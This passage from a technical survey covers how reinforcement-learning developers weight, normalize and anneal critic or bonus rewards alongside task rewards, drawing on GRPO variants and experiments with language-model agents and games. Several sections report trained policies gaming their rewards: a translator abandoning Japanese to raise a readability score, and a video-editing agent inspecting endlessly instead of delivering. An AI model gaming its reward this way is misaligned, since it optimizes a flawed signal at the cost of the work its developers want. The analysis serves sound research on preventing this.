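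In RELC's self-critique setting, Llama 2 also served as both policy and critic, but the critic was frozen, so it could not acquire the errors that the policy picked up in training. A separate toxicity classifier also supplied a task reward, which the policy could not raise just by producing text that the critic favored.

How much an outside reward helps depends on its weight relative to the majority-vote reward. Suppose five of eight answers to a question agree on a wrong result and the other three are correct. Under majority voting alone, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. Adding a correct-answer reward of the same size gives all eight answers a total reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If the vote has a weight of 0.2 instead, the correct answers earn 1 and the wrong ones 0.2. The advantages are then +1.29 for correct answers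 and −0.77 for wrong ones, the same as without the vote.

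## Scaling and normalizing the two rewards

The effect of a weight depends on the size of the rewards it multiplies, and many bonuses have no natural unit. Suppose an exploration bonus averages 0.5 per step and has a weight of 0.1, so it adds 10 over an episode of 200 steps. That is ten times the task reward if the game gives 1 point for success, but 0.2% of it if the game gives 5,000. RELC uses different critic weights for different tasks, but this means tuning the weight again for each new task.

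The size of a bonus can also drift during training. Prediction errors shrink as the agent learns and jump when it enters new surroundings, while a critic's scores usually rise. Normalization rescales the rewards so that a given weight has roughly the same effect throughout training. In language model training, it can also magnify meaningless differences between rewards.

### How random network distillation rescales its bonus

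Burda and colleagues found it difficult to choose settings that worked in every game because prediction errors vary so much in size, so they divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. Returns are a better basis for scaling than single rewards because they reflect the discount factor. For example, a constant bonus of 0.01 per step gives a return of 1 with γ = 0.99 but 10 with γ = 0.999.

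This division could cancel the fading of the bonus. If the estimate covered only the latest batch, it would shrink along with the bonus, and the agent would receive as much for familiar rooms as it once did for new ones. An estimate that covers a longer period changes more slowly. Burda and colleagues describe their bonus as disappearing over time, so their normalization evidently didn't cancel the fading.

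They also limited each reward from the game to between −1 and 1 and gave the task reward twice the weight of the bonus. The limit makes rewards comparable across games, but any two rewards above 1 count the same, even if one is worth 100 points and the other 10,000.

The inputs need rescaling too, because the fixed random network f can't adapt to their range. If f's output hardly varies from screen to screen, the prediction error carries little information about novelty. The team subtracts a running mean from each input value, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Before training, a random agent plays briefly to provide the first estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

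### Separate value estimates

The return on the combined reward is the task return plus the bonus return, so the value function can be split in the same way:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates the future task reward and V_I the future bonus. Each can use its own discount factor and handle the end of a game differently. Burda and colleagues let the bonus return continue past "game over", because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to try a dangerous passage. They end the task return at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

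Their experiments on Montezuma's Revenge tested these choices one at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus return continues past "game over" | More rooms explored, similar score |
| Two value estimates instead of one, both ending at "game over" | No benefit; one estimate did slightly better |
| Task discount factor raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | Much higher score |
| Bonus discount factor also raised to 0.999 | Worse performance |

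Separate estimates are therefore useful mainly because they allow different settings for the two rewards. The best discount factors are less certain, because those results came from only five runs per setting, and the results differed greatly when the team later ran the best setting ten times. The team suspects that chance decisions, such as turning left or right out of the first room, produce many outliers. They did not test the agent without reward normalization, so how much normalization contributes is unknown.

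### Adding the rewards before or after normalizing

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. With two rewards, a developer can normalize their sum or normalize each one before adding them.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a task reward of 1. A critic scores the answers on a ten-point scale and gives a wrong one the highest score. The last three columns show the advantages if the developer adds the rewards before normalizing, divides the critic's scores by 100 before adding them, or normalizes each reward separately.

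| Answer | Task reward | Critic's score | Added first | Scores ÷ 100, added first | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 4 | −0.10 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
| B | 0 | 9 | +1.51 | −0.49 | +0.99 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1.31 | −0.65 | −1.75 |

If the developer adds the two rewards before normalizing them, the critic's scale determines whether training favors the correct answer. Normalizing each reward separately gives the same result on either scale and ranks the correct answer first. But it also gives the wrong answer B an advantage of +0.99, so training would make B more likely. To prevent this, the critic's normalized scores would need a weight below about 0.37.

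*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

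This was tested on translation from English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured accuracy, and the other measured the readability of the Japanese. The readability scores varied more within a group, so they dominated the training signal. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One output in English received a readability score of 0.99. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The last column shows how GPT-4o-mini rated each model's translations against those of the untrained model.

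| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Separate normalization | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Noise can make a reward dominate in the same way. In another of their experiments, three rewards favored the same best action but had noise with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. Adding the rewards before normalizing let the noisiest one dominate the sum, and the policy learned more slowly than when each reward was normalized separately.

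### GDPO

NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known version of separate normalization for language models. It normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards, and some training runs failed without it.

They also argue that adding the rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers, one of which fails both tests. Using the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 if it passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both, before the batch step. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the rewards first also discards such distinctions when rewards are continuous.

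Making more distinctions can also be a drawback. If the developer cares only about the total, two answers with equal totals should be treated alike, but GDPO treats them differently when one reward is rarer than the other. In a group of eight, passing a test that only one answer passes adds 2.65, while passing a test that half the answers pass adds 1.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool use and on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. The tool-use figures are averages over five runs.

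| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool use | Accuracy | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool use | Correct format | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use | Accuracy | 39.20% | 40.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
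| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The difference for the 1.5B mathematics model is large partly because GRPO's accuracy during training began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps. On AIME, neither method beat the untrained models, which scored 29.8% and 55.4%, though most of their answers exceeded the token limit.

Even with equal scaling, the developers could not fully control the priority of each reward. Both methods maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy temporarily dropped, because writing short answers is easier than solving problems. On the 7B model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of long answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

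Other groups' results are less favorable to GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used seven rewards to train models to write code. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO on four benchmarks were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three of the four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

Hu and colleagues also point out that when rewards conflict, their sum varies less, so GRPO divides by a smaller number and makes larger updates. Suppose one answer in four is correct, and the critic scores the correct answer 0.9 lower than the others. Its total reward is only 0.1 higher than theirs, but GRPO still gives it an advantage of +1.73. If the critic scored it 1.1 lower, its advantage would be −1.73. A small change in the critic's weight can therefore reverse a full-sized update.

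Their own method, CorrGRPO, replaces the standard deviation with a number based only on the correlations between rewards. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points at the four sizes. It changes how strongly each question affects training but not the order of the answers within a group, so a critic on a ten-point scale could still outweigh the task reward.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports four failed attempts to normalize five rewards separately for a search agent. (The book calls its method GDPO, but it is not NVIDIA's GDPO.) Only one reward measured the accuracy of the answer, while the others covered behavior such as the cost of searching. Verma blames correlations among the rewards and the dilution of the accuracy signal. The theorem of Ichihara and colleagues illustrates this dilution, since five uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. But the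 attempts also differed in other ways and one ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against separate normalization itself.

All the rewards in the NVIDIA experiments came from fixed rules rather than a language model, so the same output always received the same reward. Separate normalization is riskier when the scores are noisy.

### How division amplifies a judge's noise

Suppose eight answers are equally good, and a language model that scores whole answers (usually known as a judge) gives them these scores:

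0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69

The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.012. The answer that scored 0.72 gets an advantage of +1.63, and the one that scored 0.68 gets −1.63. In a group where half the answers are correct, a correct answer gets only +1 from the task reward. The judge's random variation therefore causes a larger update than the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

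Setting the judge's temperature to zero does not guarantee stable scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the verdicts of judges at temperature zero still varied when researchers repeated the same evaluation.

The possible remedies differ greatly in strength:

| Treatment | Largest advantage from noise |
|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.63 |
| Average four judgments, then divide | About 1.6 |
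| Use at least 0.1 as the standard deviation | 0.20 |
| Average four judgments and use at least 0.1 | About 0.10 |
| Do not divide | 0.02 |

When the answers in a group are equally good, averaging four independent judgments of each answer halves the noise in the scores. It also halves their standard deviation, so dividing by it restores the noise to its former size. Averaging does help when the answers differ in quality. If an answer's true quality is one standard deviation above the group's mean, and the noise in its score is twice that standard deviation, the answer looks worse than average about 31% of the time. Averaging four judgments reduces this to about 16%. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes such sign errors in GRPO.

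Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates that the benefit levels off at two or three judges when their errors are moderately correlated.

A minimum standard deviation is effective because it leaves large differences unchanged. A half-correct group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a minimum of 0.1 does not affect it. But the minimum also weakens small, real differences. A sensible value would be close to the judge's noise, which a developer can measure by scoring the same answers several times. The tiny constant that many implementations add to the denominator doesn't serve this purpose, because it only prevents division by zero.

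Adding the rewards before normalizing limits the effect of the judge's noise in some groups. If half the answers are correct, the task reward raises the standard deviation to about 0.5, and the noise contributes at most about 0.04 to any advantage. But if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the noise is the only source of variation, and GRPO scales it up to a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the judge's weight doesn't help there, because it shrinks the scores and their standard deviation equally. Normalizing the rewards separately amplifies the noise in every group, but lowering the weight on the normalized judge scores reduces it.

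*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a judge that gives every answer the same score adds no information about their relative quality. A judge that gives nearly identical scores is more dangerous when the two rewards are normalized separately, because normalization makes its tiny differences count as much as the task reward.

### Evidence on noisy scores

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rewards came from a model trained on human preferences, so they were continuous and imperfect. Without division, the policy's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chat answers, and from 61.1% to 68.1% in creative writing. Division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The "noise" here includes any error in the reward model's scores, even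 one that would recur if the model scored the same text again, so the gain may have come from reducing consistent errors as well as random ones.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose reward averaged human votes, based on how many people had named the items it listed. If one answer in a group matched a single vote out of 40 and the others matched none, normalizing by division gave that answer the same advantage as if it had matched all 40 people. One run diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with a control on length, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

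*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that when rewards are noisy, the variance of GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a question. One response is to drop questions on which the answers hardly differ. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) kept about a tenth of its questions, plus some hard cases, and reports that training on all of them led to collapse. Such a filter can also keep questions on which the variation comes only from a noisy critic.

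*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead sets standardized scores close to zero to exactly zero. In the example with eight equal answers, this would remove the small differences but probably leave +1.63 and −1.63 unchanged. The filter would need to use the raw scores to detect that they are all nearly the same.

Another approach is to replace each score with the share of other answers it beats. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that this greatly reduced a drift toward dark pictures, even though the scores came from the same reward model. Win rates stop one extreme score from dominating, but they do not remove noise. If eight equally good answers receive slightly different scores, the top-scoring answer beats all the others and gets an advantage of +1.53.

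### The cost of not dividing

Removing the division by the standard deviation avoids amplification, but it also shrinks useful updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so updates become nearly three times smaller. For groups of 64 to 128 answers, they can be up to about ten times smaller.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation reached 29.26% accuracy but never produced the required format, possibly because correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 while the format reward was 0 or 1. Division enlarges the format reward in groups where correctness doesn't vary. Without it, those groups have little influence compared with groups whose correctness scores differ by several points.

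Division can distort a reward even when the scoring has no noise. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, two answers predict 75% and 85%, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.04 more than the lower one. If it doesn't, the higher forecast scores 0.16 less. The first outcome is four times as likely, so the two forecasts earn the same on average, as they should. But with division, the higher forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.6, so training pushes the policy toward overconfidence.

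*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias, and *AlphaBet* (2026) reports it in a forecasting agent. Division removed the information in the size of the differences and made the agent's probabilities increasingly extreme and less accurate, but the outcome it rated most likely was correct about as often as before.

### Step positions and answer lengths

When a critic scores individual steps, the developer also has to choose which steps to compare. DeepSeekMath normalizes all the steps in a group together. Suppose all the answers are equally good, and each has five steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 because the critic is less confident about later steps. After subtracting the average of 0.7, the sums from each step to the end are 0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2. Training would discourage every step after the first in every answer.

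Comparing each step only with steps at the same position in other answers removes this bias because all five differences become zero. The video-editing study normalized its critic's scores at the turn level. But position is only a rough guide to what a step does, since the third step may be a plan in one answer and a calculation in another.

Late positions also have few steps to compare. If only two of eight answers reach step 10 and they score 0.30 and 0.31 there, their normalized scores are −1 and +1. If only one answer gets that far, there is nothing to compare it with. The answers that reach late steps may also be mostly failed attempts, which would make an ordinary step look good.

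The way GRPO averages over tokens adds another bias. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. GRPO's standard formula averages within each answer first, so each token counts for −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. This favors short correct answers, but also long wrong ones, because their tokens are penalized less. Averaging over all tokens in the batch weights them equally, but gives the long answer ten times as much influence on the update as the short one.

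Verma recommends averaging within each answer if answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. By this arithmetic, averaging could make the problem worse if mainly the wrong answers are growing longer.

### Errors that normalization cannot correct

Normalization controls the size of a bonus and can compensate for drift in its scale. It doesn't change which answers the bonus favors, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. Normalizing the two rewards separately gave accuracy more influence, which kept the translation model writing Japanese, but the readability measure still gave high scores to English. In the empty-step experiments, normalizing the process reward model's scores only delayed the collapse.

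Normalization can strengthen a small but consistent error. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but a critic gives 0.01 extra to the four that contain a confident phrase. After subtracting the mean, those four have an advantage of +0.005 and the others −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1. Unlike random noise, this error pushes the policy toward the confident phrase every time.

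## Reducing the critic's weight over training

Since normalization leaves a critic's errors in the objective, developers can instead phase out the critic. They train on

r = (task reward) + λ(t) · (critic's score)

and lower the weight λ to zero as training proceeds, which researchers call annealing. The critic can then guide the policy while task reward is rare, and the task reward alone shapes the last part of training. This fails if the critic's errors do their damage before λ has fallen, or if the policy keeps the habits it learned from them.

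### Schedules

Let λ be the critic's weight, λ₀ its starting value, and x the share of the decay period that has passed. A linear schedule sets λ to λ₀(1 − x). A cubic schedule sets it to λ₀(1 − x)³, which falls faster at first. A performance-triggered schedule depends on results instead of time. For example, a developer might keep λ at 0.5 until the policy solves 20% of its training tasks, then lower it linearly to zero as that share rises to 60%.

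| Decay period completed | Linear λ | Cubic λ | Success rate (invented) | Performance-triggered λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.450 | 0.365 | 20% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 40% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.100 | 0.004 | 55% | 0.063 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.125 |

A bad habit can stop raising the policy's total reward well before λ reaches zero. Suppose the habit lowers the task reward by 0.1 and raises the critic's score by 0.4. It then raises the total reward only while λ is above 0.25, which is the first half of the linear decay but only the first fifth of the cubic one.

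In the last row, the performance-triggered rule doubles λ when the success rate drops from 55% to 50%. If the critic caused the drop, the rule gives the critic more weight while it is doing harm. A developer can prevent this by never raising λ once it has fallen, or by setting λ through a constraint on the task reward.

Annealing can also fail to take effect under GRPO. If the algorithm adds the two rewards before normalizing them, λ cancels out in groups with equal task rewards, just as the weight of a noisy judge does. The critic then keeps its full influence in those groups until λ is exactly zero.

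### Bonuses that fade without a schedule

A count bonus partly anneals itself because it shrinks with every visit, at a rate developers can adjust. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) changed how much each visit adds to the count. If each visit counts as ten, a bonus of β/√N falls to about 3% of β after 100 visits instead of 10%. For prediction-error bonuses, the predictor's learning rate similarly affects how fast the bonus shrinks. A frozen critic has no such setting, so its influence falls only if the developer lowers λ.

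Even bonuses that fade by themselves often have a decay schedule too, and its speed affects learning. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) compared decay rates in a maze of 12 rooms. At a rate of one in a million, the bonus sometimes became very small before the agent had found any goal, and the agent then struggled to learn anything useful. At half that rate, the bonus stayed large for so long that it distracted the agent from the task reward.

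How quickly to reduce the critic's weight also depends on the quality of its guidance. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025), simulated robots received a reward for behaving like an expert. Reducing that reward quickly worked better when the expert was very weak, while reducing it slowly worked better when the expert was nearly as good as an ordinary trained agent. By the same logic, a developer should phase out an unreliable critic sooner than a reliable one.

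### A comparison in grid mazes

Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, compared schedules for weighting the intrinsic reward in small grid mazes where the agent earns a reward from the environment only at the goal. They tested visit counts, random network distillation and RIDE, a bonus for actions that change the agent's compressed description of its surroundings.

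One schedule followed an S-shaped curve from the starting weight to a hundredth of it. Another was adaptive:

λ = λ₀ · min(G/H, 1)

G is the bonus the agent collected in its latest stretch of play, and H is its average bonus over earlier stretches. If an agent that averaged 8 now collects 2, the weight falls to a quarter. A variant computed H from only the latest 1,000 stretches. The table shows how many millions of steps agents needed to reach the best possible score.

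| Bonus and maze | Fixed weight | S-shaped decay | Adaptive | Adaptive, recent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, seven small rooms | 2.49 | 5.20 | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| RIDE, seven large rooms | 4.00 | 3.73 | Over 30 | 3.88 |
| RIDE, locked room | 6.63 | 6.42 | 5.93 | 4.70 |
| Random network distillation, locked room | 10.83 | 9.24 | 6.02 | 7.47 |
| Visit counts, locked room | Over 30 | 22.91 | Over 30 | Over 30 |
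| Visit counts, seven large rooms | Over 30 | Over 30 | 24.23 | 23.63 |

Reducing the weight usually helped, but no schedule was best everywhere. In the easiest maze, the S-shaped decay doubled the time RIDE needed, although most of the delay came after the agent was within 5% of the best score. The adaptive schedule failed completely with RIDE in the seven large rooms. Andres and colleagues suspect that very high early bonuses inflated the average H and so reduced the weight too much. Each result comes from only three runs.

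This adaptive rule would not suit a frozen critic. It relies on the bonus becoming scarcer as the agent learns, but a policy's critic scores usually rise during training. G would then stay above H, so λ would never fall.

### The video-editing experiment

The most detailed test with a language model critic comes from *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* by Zhao, Cao and Hu. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, to edit film trailers. The agent could view frames, analyze sound and run editing software over up to 100 turns. They trained it for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

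Each finished edit received an outcome score between 0 and 1. A rule scored the selection and ordering of shots by comparing the agent's answer with the released trailer. The score for cutting the shots to length combined a rule with the judgment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored the final stage, in which the agent adds dialogue, music and transitions.

The critic was a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored every turn three times, giving +1 for useful new information or a substantive edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition. The algorithm compared each turn's average score with the averages for the same-numbered turn in the agent's other attempts at the task. It then normalized the result, multiplied it by λ, and added it to the advantage from the outcome score.

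One version kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it along a cubic curve to zero at update 30. At update 25, λ was 0.0625.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Cutting shots to length | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
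| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the critic's reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The trained agent chose shots less well than it had before training. It scored 0.482, almost the same as the 0.478 it would have earned by selecting every shot.

### Inspecting without delivering

The agent trained with a fixed weight kept gathering evidence and often reached its limit on turns or text before delivering an edit. The table gives averages per attempt, except for the percentages.

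| Behavior | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off before finishing | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Turns with signs of self-correction | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

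This resembles step padding, but the cause must be different. The algorithm did not add up the critic's scores over later turns, and it subtracted the average at each position, so an extra turn earned nothing by itself. The scoring rules may explain it instead. Looking at a new frame could earn +1, while a valid answer file earned no credit for being valid. Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight attempts inspect the video and score +1, and two write their answer and score 0. The normalized scores are +0.54 for inspecting and −1.62 for answering. With λ = 0.5, the critic lowers the advantage of answering by 0.81, so training discourages answering unless the edit is much better than the others in its group.

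Overuse did the most harm on tasks that needed few turns. Training with a fixed critic weight raised the agent's turns from 22 to 70 for choosing shots and from 15 to 85 for ordering them. For sound and transitions, the number barely changed, from 87 to 85.

### Why the longest task gained most

Nearly nine-tenths of decayed λ's overall lead over outcome-only training comes from two tasks, sound and transitions. On the other three tasks, decayed λ averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559, which is close to no difference.

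Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation based on credit assignment. Outcome-only GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, which matters little if nearly all the turns are good. They had the critic label the untrained agent's turns and measured how evenly each attempt mixed good and bad ones:

mixing = 2 · min(good, bad) / (good + bad)

An attempt with 10 good turns and 2 bad ones scores 0.33, and one with 6 good and 6 bad scores 1. The average score was 0.65 for sound and transitions, the longest task, and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the others. A critic that separates good turns from bad ones can therefore help more on the longest task.

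The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four kinds of task, and the same critic supplied both the labels and the training reward. The longest task is also the only one without a rule in its outcome score. The critic and the outcome judge are separate models from the same family, Google's Gemini. If they share preferences, training on the critic's reward could raise the judge's scores by more than the trailers improve.

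### Two training runs and a branch

The team evaluated each agent four times on every test task and averaged the scores. This reduces the randomness from testing but not from training. The team trained one agent on the outcome score only and one with a fixed λ, using the same random seed for both. The run with a decaying λ branched off from the fixed-λ run at update 20.

The fixed-weight and decayed-weight runs share their first 20 updates, so chance differences early in training cannot explain why the fixed-weight run was cut off in 44.1% of attempts and the decayed-weight run in 6.2%. Chance could still have affected the last 30 updates, but the gap is large and consistent with the falling outcome score in the fixed-weight run. The lead of 0.447 over 0.413 is less certain because each score comes from a single run, and the variation between seeds is unknown.

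The team also chose the decay window after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer with a new task would have to guess the window or go through a failed run first. The experiment did not test other windows or an abrupt cut in the critic's weight at update 20. It also did not test the simpler remedy of stopping the fixed-weight run at update 30. The team saved a version of the model every two updates but reports test scores only for the final versions.

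### Habits that outlast the critic

The agent whose critic weight was reduced to zero trained on the outcome score alone for its last 20 updates, but it still behaved differently from the outcome-only agent, which never had a critic. The number of images it viewed was 77% of the way from the outcome-only agent's to the fixed-weight agent's. For tool calls it was 42% of the way, and for attempts cut off it was 13%.

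This pattern makes sense because the task reward removes only the habits it penalizes. An attempt that delivers nothing scores zero, so training strongly discourages running out of turns. Viewing a few more frames doesn't lower the score if the agent still finishes, so training does little to discourage it. Annealing can therefore preserve useful habits, but also wasteful or undesirable ones that the outcome score doesn't measure.

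The decayed agent wrote more reasoning per turn than the fixed-weight agent, even though both started from the same version at update 20, so training without the critic must also have affected how much reasoning it wrote. Measurements at updates 20 and 30 would show which habits were fading and which were still growing.

### Other experiments with language models

Two other experiments compare no bonus, a constant bonus and a decaying one. The video figures are scores from 0 to 1, and the others are percentages.

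| Experiment and measure | No bonus | Constant weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video editing, overall | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| SophiaVL-R1, MathVista | 69.9 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| SophiaVL-R1, MMMU | 58.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| CDE, four mathematics benchmarks | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 to 50.6 |

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A smaller model scored its reasoning as a whole from 0 to 1, and the reward for an answer was

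R = (outcome reward) + γ · 0.3 · e^(−t/T) · (reasoning score)

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The critic's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.11, so it never disappears. The factor γ is 1 unless wrong answers receive a higher average reasoning score than correct ones. If they average 0.8 and the correct ones 0.5, γ is e^(−0.3), or 0.74.

The table shows the results without γ, which isolates the effect of annealing. The model did worse than plain GRPO on five of seven benchmarks with a constant critic weight, but better on six with annealing. Including γ improved all seven. Most of these gains are only a point or two. The formula also adds the rewards before normalizing them, so annealing could not weaken the critic in groups with equal outcome rewards.

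Fan and colleagues also compared their exponential curve with a linear one over the same range, and the exponential version scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher on two benchmarks. They conclude that having a decay matters more than its shape. But their baseline for both curves was the untrained model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the decay from the benefit of the training.

In the CDE experiments, which rewarded the policy's own surprise and used no critic, the shape of the schedule seemed to matter. Dai and colleagues averaged 48.7% with linear decay, 49.7% with a cosine curve and 50.6% when they removed the bonus abruptly. Linear decay was hardly better than no bonus. They argue that exploration needs to stay strong early on, and that gentler schedules weaken it too soon.

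Rewards from fixed rules can also help early in training and do harm later. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent without a reward for calling tools did not learn to use them, because its first attempts produced mostly programming errors. When the reward remained, the agent took more and more turns, its answers became too long and its accuracy fluctuated. The method therefore lowers the reward's weight over time. *ToolRL* (2025) also reports that changing the scale of rewards during training helps models move from simple to complex tool use.

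Schedules for the critic's weight differ in direction and end point. *CURIO* (2026) reduces a curiosity bonus along a cosine curve to a minimum above zero, so the bonus remains in the objective. *Self-Credit* (2026) weakens a penalty for repeated failed searches to allow more exploration late in training. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reverses the usual order, training on the outcome alone for 50 updates before adding step-level rewards.

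### When decay starts too late

A long period with the critic is not always harmful. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained a model to answer questions by searching documents. Language model judges scored its reasoning and whether it had found enough information. The weight of these extra rewards was

a = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

In a 500-step run, this weight would still be 0.99 at step 400, then fall to 0.5 at step 450 and 0.05 at step 480. The trained model was on average 5.8% more accurate than earlier methods, so keeping the judges' rewards for most of training did not cause the kind of decline seen in the video experiment.

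The difference may come from the quality of the judges. The judge that assessed the information had access to the correct answer, which makes its scores harder to exploit. The critic in the video experiment worked without a reference answer and was already doing harm three-fifths of the way through training.

Late decay is most dangerous when the policy has nearly stopped solving the task. If only one in 1,000 of the policy's answers is correct, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, so removing the critic leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. The policy that answered every AIME problem with the same opening sentence reached this state within 100 steps, so a schedule that held λ constant for 90% of training would have started reducing it far too late.

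The video editor was probably still recoverable at update 50, since it finished more than half of its attempts. Starting the decay at updates 30, 40 and 50 of the same fixed-weight run would test this.

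## Keeping the task reward in charge

Annealing limits how long a critic can influence a policy, but not how much task reward the policy loses in the meantime. Developers can instead give the task reward priority over the critic's bonus whenever the two conflict, either by building that rule into the training objective or by counting the critic's score only when an answer is correct.

Anchoring complicates training, so it is worthwhile only if ordinary bonuses do harm. Experiments in games show that they can, even when the agent has found no loophole to exploit.

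### Bonuses in games that don't need them

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested four exploration bonuses on the same game-playing agent, Rainbow, training it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The bonuses were random network distillation, Pathak's curiosity bonus and two versions of the pseudo-count. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which uses no bonus and takes a random action now and then.

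In Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and random network distillation averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy exploration did poorly. In six other games known for being hard to explore, no bonus did visibly better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy did much better than the bonuses. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others.

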